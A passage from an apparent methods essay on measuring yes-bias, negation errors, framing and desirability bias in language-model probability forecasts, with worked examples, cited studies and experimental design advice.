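The trader bets against both outcomes when the two prices sum to more than one, and on both when they sum to less than one. The trader profits either way, so the measure does not show whether the sum is above or below one and cannot distinguish a yes-bias from a no-bias.

| Event | Complement | Sum excess | Guaranteed profit *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
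| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.057 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.069 |

The measure penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. This makes sense for betting, where probabilities of 0.01 and 0.11 imply very different odds. It is a drawback for studying response biases, because a bias of the same size gets a different score depending on the model's underlying probability estimate.

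Paleka and colleagues counted a pair as a failure when *V* was at least 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of the pairs built from questions on forecasting websites and 52% of those built from news articles. Its average profit scores were 0.07 and 0.08 respectively, roughly what a forecaster would get for giving an event a probability of 0.50 and its complement 0.75.

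Those figures are two years old, and negation may not have been the main problem even then. When the second question only reworded the first, o1-mini failed on 56% and 53% of the pairs, so its answers seem to have been unstable in general.

Positive and negative errors cancel in a signed average. If the two probabilities sum to 1.20 for one item and 0.80 for another, the signed average excess over one is zero, but the average absolute excess is 0.20. Li and colleagues report both measures for Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev's probabilities and Qwen's stated numbers had the same signed average, +0.054, but the average absolute excess was 0.064 for Jev and 0.122 for Qwen. Jev leaned slightly towards "yes" on most items, while Qwen's sums were usually close to one but occasionally far off.

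Random variation inflates any unsigned measure. Suppose a model has no answering pull, but each answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum of two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, and the average absolute excess is about 0.056. To allow for this, Li and colleagues sent every question to Jev twice and used the differences between the paired answers to estimate that random variation alone would produce an absolute excess of 0.013. Jev's actual absolute excess was 0.064, about five times as large.

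In a study of desirability, the signed average is the main result because it estimates the answering pull. A signed average near zero can come from coherent answers or from large errors that cancel, and we can tell which by looking at the absolute average and its noise level.

### Forecasters that answer related questions separately

People usually ask a model questions one at a time, in conversations that share no memory. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 this way. They gave it web search and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and asked about the complements in separate queries. The squared difference between each pair's sum and one averaged 0.047, the same as if every pair had summed to about 0.78 or 1.22.

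Most of the error was random. Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the squared excess by 76%, from 0.047 to 0.011. If the runs vary independently, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the random part and none of the systematic part. This implies that the random part of the original squared excess was about 0.040 and the systematic part about 0.007. The square root of 0.007 is about 0.08, so the two probabilities would still typically miss a sum of one by about 0.08, however many runs were averaged.

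GPT-5.1 also forecast the complements less accurately. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), was 0.152 for the original questions and 0.176 for the complements, where lower is better. If the model's beliefs were right on average, the same shift in both forecasts would worsen both scores equally. The difference suggests that GPT-5.1 had more trouble with the negative questions, or that its beliefs were themselves biased.

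Some models come much closer to coherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. They also measured incoherence as a guaranteed profit, but per dollar staked. For a single pair, this is half the absolute difference between the pair's sum and one. The average profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The 14 events include the complement of each event, so the sums of GPT-OSS-120B's pairs differed from one by at most about 0.004 on average.

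Estimating the probability that a return falls in a given range may be easier than judging an exam or a product launch, since a model can count how many past returns fell in each range. Andrews and Sarkar also found that adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. A sentence about who hopes for which outcome also adds text, so an experimenter who compares a prompt containing it with a bare prompt may be measuring the effect of a longer prompt.

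Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the complement check. Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 each group of related questions with its earlier forecasts and told it to make the forecasts consistent. The contradictions disappeared, but the Brier score got 4% worse. An experimenter who asks both questions in one conversation may likewise get two numbers that sum to one only because the model adjusted the second to fit the first.

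### What support theory predicts for people

Psychologists have a theory of when people's probabilities should sum to one. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, proposes that people judge how strongly the evidence supports each description of an outcome and then compare the strengths. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

where *s* is the strength of support. If passing has a support of 6 and not passing has 4, the judgments are 0.60 and 0.40. The two judgments always sum to one, because both divide by the same total.

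With three or more outcomes, the theory predicts sums above one. Suppose three candidates each have a support of 4. When people are asked about one candidate, they lump the other two together as "someone else", which might have a support of only 6 instead of 8. Each candidate then gets a probability of 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40, and the three probabilities sum to 1.20.

The evidence that probability estimates for two complementary outcomes sum to one is mixed. Windschitl's students gave numerical estimates that came close to this, perhaps only because they remembered to divide 100 points between the outcomes. Their verbal ratings contradict the prediction. The ratings rose when the evidence favoured both rivals, but the formula gives each rival 0.50 whether both supports are 4 or both are 8. Macchi and colleagues also found sums below one.

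Language models don't follow the theory reliably. Li and colleagues asked about three labels, exactly one of which applied to each text. Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, which is more than one, as the theory predicts for people, but Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71. The theory also predicts that spelling out a complement ("B or C" instead of "not A") raises its probability, but doing so lowered the probability in both models.

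*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5's answers with a large set of human judgments, and GPT-5 did better than people. According to Li and colleagues, it satisfied the two-outcome rule almost perfectly. But satisfying this rule is not evidence against wishful thinking in either people or models. In support theory, a preference that inflated the support for passing from 6 to 9 would move the judgments to 0.69 and 0.31, which still sum to one.

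### Shrinkage towards 50%

A forecaster whose estimates shrink towards 50% can also pass the complement check, even though its probabilities are distorted. It can then appear to be swayed by desirability when no preference is involved.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, explain such shrinkage with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. In this model, a person imagines *N* cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation centred on 50%. If the strength of the prior is β, the average report is

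*N* / (*N* + 2β) × *p* + β / (*N* + 2β)

With eight imagined cases and β = 1, this is 0.8*p* + 0.1, so a belief of 0.30 becomes 0.34 and a belief of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The reports still sum to one, because 0.8*p* + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.1 add up to 0.8 + 0.2 for any *p*.

The trouble starts when an experimenter compares good events with bad ones that have a different *base rate*, meaning that they happen more or less often. Suppose that the model's beliefs match the base rates and nobody's wishes affect its answers:

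| Events | Belief | Report | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good events happen 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.34 | +0.04 |
| Bad events happen 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.18 | +0.08 |

The model overestimates bad events by more than good ones, so it looks pessimistic. If good events happened 10% of the time and bad ones 30%, the errors would swap and the same model would look optimistic. Under the response model, the errors in the table would give an answering pull of (0.04 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.06 and a desirability shift of (0.04 − 0.08) / 2 = −0.02. Both are false. Asking about the complements shows that the pull is false, because the sum excess is zero, but it does not correct the false pessimism.

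The remedy is to compare good and bad events with the same base rate or, better, to make the same event wanted in one version of the question and unwanted in another. Shrinkage then affects both versions alike, but it can still make a real effect look smaller. If a preference moves a belief of 0.30 up to 0.40 or down to 0.20, the reported probabilities are 0.42 and 0.26. Half the gap between them is 0.08, although the belief moved by 0.10 in each direction.

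Zhu and Griffiths looked for shrinkage in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all now old. They asked about 24 pairs of future events and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One sum adds the probabilities of A and of "B and not A", then subtracts the probability of "A or B". Because it adds two terms and subtracts one, a model that reported 0.8*p* + 0.1 in place of each probability *p* would get 0.1 instead of zero. A sum with two more added terms than subtracted terms would give 0.2. The models' errors grew with the number of extra added terms, as people's do.

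An answering pull of 0.1 would produce the same pattern, because it also adds 0.1 for each extra term. A complement pair can distinguish the two explanations, because shrinkage gives a sum excess of zero and the pull gives 0.20. The pattern also doesn't require a prior centred on 50%. If a forecaster misreads one imagined case in ten, the average report is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which is again 0.8*p* + 0.1.

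It is unclear how much current models shrink their forecasts towards 50%. Yuan and colleagues mention earlier evidence that language models do this, but when they pushed GPT-5.1's forecasts away from 50% to correct for it, the Brier score got slightly worse. An experimenter should therefore measure shrinkage in the model under study, for example on draws from an urn with known proportions.

### Negation as a language problem

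So far we have assumed that the model understands both questions. If it sometimes overlooks "not", or gives the probability of passing when asked for the probability of not passing, its average answer to the negative question moves towards its answer to the positive one. If a share *k* of its answers to the negative question contain this error, the sum excess is *k*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the model's belief that the event will happen. With *k* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.70, the average answer to the negative question is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40, and the excess is +0.10. With the same *k* and *p* = 0.30, the excess is −0.10.

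The way the excess changes with belief therefore helps to identify the cause:

| Cause | Excess at belief 0.70 | Excess at belief 0.30 | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering pull of 0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| "Not" overlooked a quarter of the time | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Shrinkage to 0.8*p* + 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal and opposite desirability shift | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To look for this pattern, the experimenter should sort the items by their answers in a separate run of the positive question. If the same run is used both to sort the items and to compute the sums, a randomly high answer raises both the apparent belief and the excess over one, which creates a false slope.

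Negation errors also look like shrinkage toward 0.5. Converting the 0.40 into a probability of passing gives 0.60, and averaging that with 0.70 gives 0.65, which is closer to 0.5 than the model's belief. Averaging the two answers is the usual way to cancel a yes-bias, but it introduces a new error if the model misreads the negative question.

Moral dilemmas show how hard it can be to tell overlooked negation from a pull towards "disagree". Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" take an action. They converted every answer into support for the action and introduced the Negation Sensitivity Index, which is the highest rate of support under any phrasing minus the lowest. The index is unsigned, but they also report the sum of the agreement rates for "should" and "should not", minus one. This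 was −0.54 for four small open models, −0.08 for American commercial models and +0.16 for a group of Chinese models.

Elkins and Chun interpret the −0.54 as a sign that the small models overlooked negation, because they agreed with "should" and "should not" at similarly low rates. But in one of the dilemmas, the small models agreed 52% of the time that a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery, and never agreed that he should not. If they had overlooked "not", they would have agreed with both statements about equally often. A tendency to answer "disagree" fits this result better.

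"Should" and "should not" are also not exact complements, since an action can be permissible without being required. This probably matters little here, because human coders found that view in only 1 of 198 responses.

**Answers for the wrong outcome.** The same coders found that the model's reasoning contradicted its decision in 13% of the responses, and in 32% of those from the small open models. The models had to give the decision before the reasoning, so they could not correct the decision afterwards. In a forecasting study, a model might similarly explain why a student will probably pass and then give 70 as the probability of not passing. Asking the model to restate the outcome beside its number makes such errors easier to find.

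Some negated questions invite agreement. "Is it not correct that she will come?" can be a literal question about whether the statement is incorrect, or a way of saying "she will come, won't she?" The two readings call for opposite answers. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) measured the difference with 29 models, mostly open, and turned step-by-step reasoning off or down where they could. In a typical item, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is whether it is probable that Savir will be there.

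When the negative question used "incorrect" or "invalid", the models answered 52.3% of the items correctly. With "not correct" or "not valid", accuracy fell to 33.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Accuracy that far below chance suggests that Sonnet consistently read the question as a request for agreement. Many English speakers would read it the same way, so accepting only the literal reading may exaggerate the failure.

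"Does it not follow that...?" was the worst wording, at 29.2%. "Is it false that...?" was the best negative wording, at 58.4%, but it was still below the positive questions, at 67.6% to 71.4%.

Some of these errors come from yes-bias or no-bias. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately for items where "yes" was correct and items where "no" was correct. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on both. The items are yes/no questions about logic, so the percentages don't carry over to numerical forecasts. However, a forecasting question like "Will the launch not succeed?" has the same ambiguity. "What is the probability that the launch does not succeed?" avoids it. Li and colleagues avoided it in yes/no questions by asking "Is it true that the label is not...?"

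Li and colleagues also asked about some complements by naming the other two labels instead of using "not". Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.17 below the coherent value when the question contained "not" and 0.23 below when it didn't. Misreading "not" therefore wasn't the main cause of the low numbers for complements.

### Writing a true complement

All of these calculations assume that exactly one of the two outcomes will happen. A coherent model will seem to have a no-bias if the questions leave a possible outcome uncovered, and a yes-bias if they overlap.

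| Event | Flawed complement | Problem | True complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home team wins | The away team wins | A draw is neither | The home team does not win |
| The product goes on sale by 30 June | The product goes on sale after 30 June | It may never go on sale | The product has not gone on sale by the end of 30 June |
| The first official estimate of inflation is above 3.0% | The first official estimate is below 3.0% | It may be exactly 3.0% | The first official estimate is 3.0% or lower |
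| The first official estimate of inflation is above 3.0% | The revised estimate is 3.0% or lower | A revision can make both true or both false | The first official estimate is 3.0% or lower |

The resulting errors can be larger than the bias under study. Suppose a model gives the product a 60% chance of going on sale by 30 June, a 25% chance of going on sale later and a 15% chance of never going on sale. Its answers to the flawed pair are 0.60 and 0.25. The sum excess of −0.15 suggests an answering pull of −0.075, even though the model is perfectly coherent.

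A few rules prevent most of these problems:

- **Leave no third outcome.** The questions should state what happens after a draw, a cancellation or a missing result. If a cancelled launch counts as "not succeeding", both questions have to say so.
- **Use the same deadline**, including the time zone if the result could arrive near midnight.
- **Use the same resolution source**, meaning the publication or person that decides what happened, and the same version of its figures.
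- **Keep the background text identical.** Li and colleagues began every question about an item with the same paragraph, which defined the three labels and stated that exactly one applied. Only the final question changed.
- **Change as few words as possible**, and avoid negative questions that invite agreement. Replacing "does not pass" with "fails" may change both the event and how pleasant the wording is.

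Someone should then check that the statements in each pair are true negations of each other. Paleka and colleagues had a language model reject pairs whose resolution criteria failed this test. Yuan and colleagues also used a model as a judge, then read 50 of the approved pairs and found no errors. The error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 pairs without an error. In a desirability study with a few dozen items, a person can read every pair and look for an outcome that would make both statements true or both false.

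## Separating good and bad wording from wanted and unwanted outcomes

An experimenter who asks for the probability that a student "fails", instead of "does not pass", avoids the negation but introduces an unpleasant word. Such words can affect people's judgements even when the facts are the same. For example, people judge ground beef more favourably when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". This is *attribute framing*, one of the types of framing distinguished in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998). Describing a single feature positively or negatively moves people's evaluations in the same direction. According to *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a common explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat".

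Words like "pass", "win" and "recover" sound good largely because people want to do these things. A preference for pleasant words and a preference for wanted outcomes will therefore both raise a model's estimate for "passes" and lower its estimate for "fails". The phrase "does not pass" separates the two preferences because it uses a pleasant word for an unwanted outcome, but it also adds a negation.

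### Four questions about one exam

The solution is to ask about the same exam in four ways, each in a fresh conversation. So far *w* has stood for all the wording shifts together. From here on, *w* is the shift from a favourable word, reversed for an unfavourable one, and *n* is the shift from negation. If passing is the wanted outcome, the response model gives:

| "What is the probability that the student…" | Outcome | Word | Reported probability |
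|---|---|---|---|
| passes | wanted | favourable | *p* + *a* + *d* + *w* |
| does not fail | wanted | unfavourable | *p* + *a* + *d* − *w* + *n* |
| fails | unwanted | unfavourable | 1 − *p* + *a* − *d* − *w* |
| does not pass | unwanted | favourable | 1 − *p* + *a* − *d* + *w* + *n* |

The first two questions describe the same outcome, so subtracting one answer from the other cancels the belief, the answering pull and the desirability shift. The same is true of the last two:

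pass − not fail = 2*w* − *n*

not pass − fail = 2*w* + *n*

Adding these equations cancels *n*, and subtracting the first from the second cancels *w*:

*w* = [(pass − not fail) + (not pass − fail)] / 4

*n* = [(not pass − fail) − (pass − not fail)] / 2

Suppose a model answers 0.67 for "passes", 0.59 for "does not fail", 0.41 for "fails" and 0.45 for "does not pass". The answer for "passes" is 0.08 higher than for "does not fail", and the answer for "does not pass" is 0.04 higher than for "fails". The word shift is (0.08 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.03, and the negation shift is (0.04 − 0.08) / 2 = −0.02. This model adds three percentage points for a pleasant word, subtracts three for an unpleasant one, and subtracts two when the question contains "not".

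The four answers also determine the answering pull, *a*. They add up to 2 + 4*a* + 2*n*, so with *n* = −0.02, a total of 2.12 gives *a* = 0.04. Removing the pull and the wording shifts from any of the answers leaves *p* + *d* = 0.60. For "passes", for example, 0.67 − 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.60.

The experimenter still cannot separate belief from desire with four answers, just as they could not with answers about an event and its complement. The student's passing is the wanted outcome in every question, so a belief of 0.60 with no desirability shift fits the answers as well as a belief of 0.50 with a shift of 0.10. To separate the two, the experimenter also has to vary which outcome is wanted.

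Asking only "passes" and "fails" gives a worse result. Half the difference between those answers, plus one half, is (0.67 − 0.41) / 2 + 0.5 = 0.63, which includes the word shift as well as the belief and the desire. With "passes" and "does not pass", the same calculation gives 0.61. The effect of the favourable word cancels because it appears in both questions, so the only wording error left is half the negation shift.

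### What the two estimates can miss

The word shift *w* averages the effects of two opposite words, so it hides any difference in their size. In some pairs, one word is the normal way to describe the situation and the other stands out. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021) give winning and losing as an example in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, and cite evidence that the word that stands out carries a stronger evaluation. If "pass" adds 0.01 and "fail" subtracts 0.05, the formula gives 0.03, the same as if each word had shifted the estimate by 0.03.

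The formula also assumes that a word keeps its tone when negated, so that "does not pass" gets a higher probability because it contains "pass". A model might instead respond to the tone of the whole phrase, treating "does not pass" as bad news and "does not fail" as good news. The tone would then always match whether the outcome is wanted, and the estimate of *p* + *d* from these four questions would include its effect.

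A model that sometimes overlooks "not" produces a false word shift. If it overlooks "not" a quarter of the time and its belief in passing is 0.70, its average answers, in the order of the table, are 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.40. The formulas then give *w* = 0.05 and *n* = 0. With a belief of 0.30, they give *w* = −0.05. A true preference for pleasant words should give *w* the same sign at both beliefs, so the experimenter needs some items where the good outcome is likely and some where it is unlikely.

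A third possible outcome has the opposite effect. Suppose a coherent model gives 0.60 to passing, 0.37 to failing and 0.03 to missing the exam. Its answers are 0.60, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.40, which imply *w* = 0 and *n* = 0.03. The word shift is correct, but the apparent negation shift is the chance of missing the exam.

*w* is also estimated more precisely than *n*. If each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error from a single item is 0.025 for *w* and 0.05 for *n*. With 25 items, these fall to 0.005 and 0.01.

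### Gain and loss framing in advice

Language models respond to framing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models, now old, for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) looked at framing in more detail, in advice about high-stakes decisions.

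The study has 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In each, a user is considering a risky step and asks what to do. One user, for example, might invest $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The prompt states that the chance of a good outcome is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, using one of three frames. At 60%, the frames are:

- **Neutral:** the estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%.
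- **Gain:** there is a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome.
- **Loss:** there is a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to a positive financial outcome.

Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the step's risk on a scale of 1 to 5. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss frames in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%). Only 42 of these switched between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 cases, "uncertain" under the gain frame became "no" under the loss frame, and in another 681, "yes" became "uncertain".

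| Model | Recommendation changed | Rise in risk rating under the loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.12 |

Random variation explains only a small part of the difference between frames. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, recommendations differed in 34.3% of comparisons between frames but in only 7.1% of comparisons between repetitions of the same prompt. Human raters who did not know which frame a model had seen also judged that its answers presented the step as riskier under the loss frame (3.51 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale).

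The loss frame uses the same word "positive" as the gain frame and adds "not", so despite its name it contains no unfavourable word. The comparison resembles "passes" against "does not pass". A difference between the frames could come from the negation, or from the switch from the probability of success to the probability of its absence.

The results at different probabilities make it unlikely that the models overlooked the word "not". The loss frame raised the risk rating by 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. In the 20% case, a model that overlooked "not" would have read an 80% chance of not succeeding as an 80% chance of success and rated the step as less risky. The models seem instead to have reacted to the size of the number given for the bad outcome. This fits an explanation that Kreiner and Gamliel describe in *The Role of Attention in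 Attribute Framing* as an alternative to the word-association theory: people attend to the outcome that the description mentions and neglect its complement.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%. Replacing both frames with a single sentence that stated both probabilities reduced it to 6.7%. The second result is useful for anyone building an advice system, but it was bound to happen, because once the two frames are the same sentence, only the variation between repetitions remains.

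### Why advice differs from a probability estimate

In this study the prompt gave the models the probability, so they never had to estimate it. A model could repeat the 60% correctly under every frame and still change its advice. This change is not a desirability effect, because the user wants the same outcome under both frames.

The 32.4% also can't be converted directly into a shift in probability. Suppose a model advises against any step with less than a 40% chance of success. If the loss frame lowers its estimate from 41% to 39%, the advice changes even though the estimate moved by only two percentage points. The advice could also change with no change in the estimate, if the model gives more weight to a loss that the prompt mentions.

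Inconsistent advice is also easier to defend than inconsistent probabilities. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's priorities often do not settle which of two options is better. When they don't, it is not an error to choose differently when the options are described differently. Most of the scenarios in Zhang and colleagues' study leave the user's priorities open, so "no" and "uncertain" may both be acceptable. This defence doesn't apply to the exam questions, where the probabilities of passing and not passing must sum to one.

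### The objection that frames carry information

McKenzie and colleagues have a second argument, which does apply to probabilities. It goes back to *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006). Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning they are always true or false together, without being *information equivalent*. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

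Speakers rarely choose their wording at random. They are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, and listeners infer that it was. In another experiment, people describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to mention its successes, rather than its failures, when they knew the team was strong. A manager who gives a larger budget to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be making good use of the evidence.

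Pander Maat and colleagues found that people who describe a current situation tend to name the larger group, while people who describe a change tend to name the group that has grown. So a teacher who mentions an exam's fail rate hints that it is high or rising. A language model learns from text written by people with these habits, so it could pick up the same cues.

An example shows how large a reasonable shift could be. Suppose half of all students with a certain record pass, and the people asking about them often know a little more than they write down. They ask about failing in 55% of the cases where the student will fail and 45% of those where the student will pass, and about passing in the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failing is 0.55 given a question about failing, and the probability of passing is 0.55 given a question about passing. A model that reasons perfectly will give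 both answers, and their sum of 1.10 will look like a yes-bias.

The four-question set can help distinguish a reasonable inference from a preference for pleasant words. If "does not fail" gives the same hint as "fails", and "does not pass" the same hint as "passes", then both negated questions get 0.45. The formulas then give *n* = −0.10, *a* = 0.05 and a word shift of *w* = 0, so the inference looks like a yes-bias combined with a bias against negation. It makes "fails" more probable than "does not pass", whereas a preference for pleasant words does the opposite. A clearly positive *w* is therefore hard to explain as a reasonable inference, unless the negated questions give different hints from the plain ones.

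The risk is greater when the wording of the evidence changes. Saying in a scouting report that a player "made 40%" of his shots suggests a better player than saying he "missed 60%". If the experimenter pairs the favourable wording with the wanted outcome, a model that responds to it by giving the player's team a higher chance of winning will appear to show desirability bias. This is another reason to keep the background text identical.

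### Replying to the objection and testing it

A wording shift may be reasonable, as the objection shows, but that does not make it a desirability effect. A model that treats "fails" as evidence about the outcome would give the same answer if nobody cared about the result. An experimenter studying desirability has to remove the shift whether or not it is reasonable.

Whether the shift is an error depends on how the wording was chosen. If a school prints the same question about failing on every form, the wording is not evidence about any particular student, and a model that changes its estimate because of it is making an error. Wordings assigned at random in an experiment are equally uninformative, but the model lacks this information unless the prompt includes it.

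The experimenter can tell the model that a computer chose at random whether to ask about passing or failing. If the shift in its estimates disappears, the model was probably treating the wording as evidence. If the shift remains, the result is harder to interpret, as research on people shows.

Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, asked 439 students to rate a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrase, others that a computer had picked it at random. The students rated the player higher in the "made" version, and knowing that the choice was random did not detectably reduce the difference. Leong suspects that people draw inferences from the choice of phrase too automatically for explicit knowledge to stop them, just as a smile may look happy even to someone who knows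 a nervous disorder causes it. But the result would be the same if people simply liked the word "made".

Leong then had 73 pairs of students play a game. One player saw two cups and described one of them as partly full or partly empty, and the other player guessed whether it was fuller or emptier than the hidden cup. When both players gained from a correct guess, the guessers said "fuller" 76% of the time after a "full" message and 33% of the time after an "empty" one. When the describer gained from wrong guesses, the figures were 51% and 50%. People can therefore stop drawing conclusions from a frame. But the game measured only those conclusions, not whether the cup seemed better or worse, so it doesn't show whether a liking for pleasant words would also disappear.

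*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports a similar contrast in six experiments with 1,211 people. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose a frame only occasionally weakened the framing effect, while giving the speaker and listener competing interests weakened it consistently. The second method is risky for studying desirability, because a prompt about competing interests introduces new preferences.

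**Supplying all the relevant evidence** can reduce framing effects, because a hint matters less to someone who already has the facts. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong et al., 2017) found that people who knew more about basketball showed a smaller framing effect for a basketball player, but not for a medical treatment. Another experiment showed that inferences alone can create the effect. One group saw a framed description and wrote down what they took to be the usual standard. A second group received these guesses with a full, unframed description, and their ratings differed in the same way as in an ordinary framing experiment.

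For the exam, the prompt could state that 60 of the last 100 students with this record passed and 40 did not. The questioner might still know something about this particular student, so a random draw from an urn is a stricter test. If 60 of 100 tickets read "pass" and 40 read "fail", the probability of drawing a "pass" ticket is 0.60 however the question is worded, and any shift with the wording is an error.

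A result of zero on the urn is less informative, because the model only has to read off a proportion and may still respond to wording when it has to weigh evidence about a real student. The models that Yongsatianchot and Marsella tested showed no desirability effect for urn draws, but one showed a large effect for a football match. The experimenter should therefore run the fully specified version alongside the ordinary one and compare the two values of *w*.

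### Parting the word from the wish

The simplest approach is to avoid evaluative words. The prompt can define the result as K if the student scores 50 or more and M if the student scores less, and then ask for the probability of K. This also avoids negation. The model will still infer that K is a pass, so K is still the wanted outcome even though the prompt no longer uses a pleasant word for it. Labels can themselves affect the answer, as Huang's results for "A" and "B" showed, so K should mean passing in half of the prompts and failing in the other half.

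Some topics already have neutral words. Pander Maat and colleagues contrast lopsided pairs such as winning and losing with symmetrical ones such as dogs and cats, where neither word is the default. If a question asks whether the next animal adopted from a shelter will be a dog or a cat, neither answer is good or bad until someone in the scenario hopes for one of them. The two answers cover every possibility only if the shelter has no other animals.

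Another approach keeps the pleasant word but makes it describe something unwanted. For a supporter of one team, a rival's victory is bad news in a good word. Suppose Northfield plays Easton in a match that cannot end in a draw. The model's belief that Northfield will win is 0.50, with an answering pull of 0.04, a desirability shift of 0.05 and a word shift of 0.03:

| The person in the scenario supports | "Northfield wins" | "Northfield loses" |
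|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Easton | 0.52 | 0.56 |

An experimenter who used only the Northfield supporter would take half the difference between 0.62 and 0.46, which is 0.08, and might attribute all of it to wishful thinking, even though 0.03 comes from the wording. Comparing the two supporters on the same question avoids this mistake, giving (0.62 − 0.52) / 2 = 0.05 for one question and (0.56 − 0.46) / 2 = 0.05 for the other. Each question is worded the same way for both supporters, so the effect of the wording cancels, along with the belief and the answering pull. The experimenter doesn't need to know the true chance that Northfield will win.

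In some medical tests, the positive-sounding word names the unwanted result. A patient who fears an infection, for example, hopes to test "negative" rather than "positive". These items are poor evidence on their own, because the medical meanings are so common in training data that the words may have lost their ordinary tone for a model. When included among many other items, they help to show whether an effect depends on the wording or on which outcome is wanted.

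The most flexible option is an outcome that is good for one party and bad for another. A higher wheat price helps a farmer selling grain and hurts a baker buying flour. The question "What is the probability that wheat costs more than $6 a bushel on 1 March?" contains no word that clearly favours either of them. Rents, exchange rates and court rulings work the same way.

The two parties need to have the same information and no influence over the result. Otherwise, a model might reasonably raise its estimate because the farmer has noticed a poor harvest. The experimenter should also randomly assign which outcome each party hopes for. In a different item, the farmer and the baker could swap occupations, or the scenario could drop the occupations and state only that one person has a contract that pays if the price rises and the other has one that pays if it falls.

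## Designing an experiment in which only the preference changes

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have run experiments in which they decide which outcome a participant will hope for. These experiments show how to change a preference without changing the event, and how easily something else can change along with the preference.

### Three designs from research on people

The oldest design, which Krizan and Windschitl describe in their 2007 review, comes from a 1953 card experiment by Irwin. Students learned what share of the cards in a pack carried a mark and whether drawing a marked card would win or lose them points. They then said whether they expected to draw one. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost points. The share of marked cards was the same in both cases, and nobody could influence the draw.

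In the early card experiments, the experimenter who announced what a marked card was worth also asked for the prediction, and could have given away the hoped-for answer by tone of voice. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, had a computer show the values to the student and hid them from the experimenter. Every pack contained two marks, such as Z and Y, one worth +$1, $0 or −$1 and the other always worth $0. Students won or lost this money whatever they had predicted, and earned another 25 cents for each correct prediction. They predicted the mark whose value varied 68.7% of the time when it was worth a dollar, 50.0% when it was worth nothing and 38.0% when it cost a dollar.

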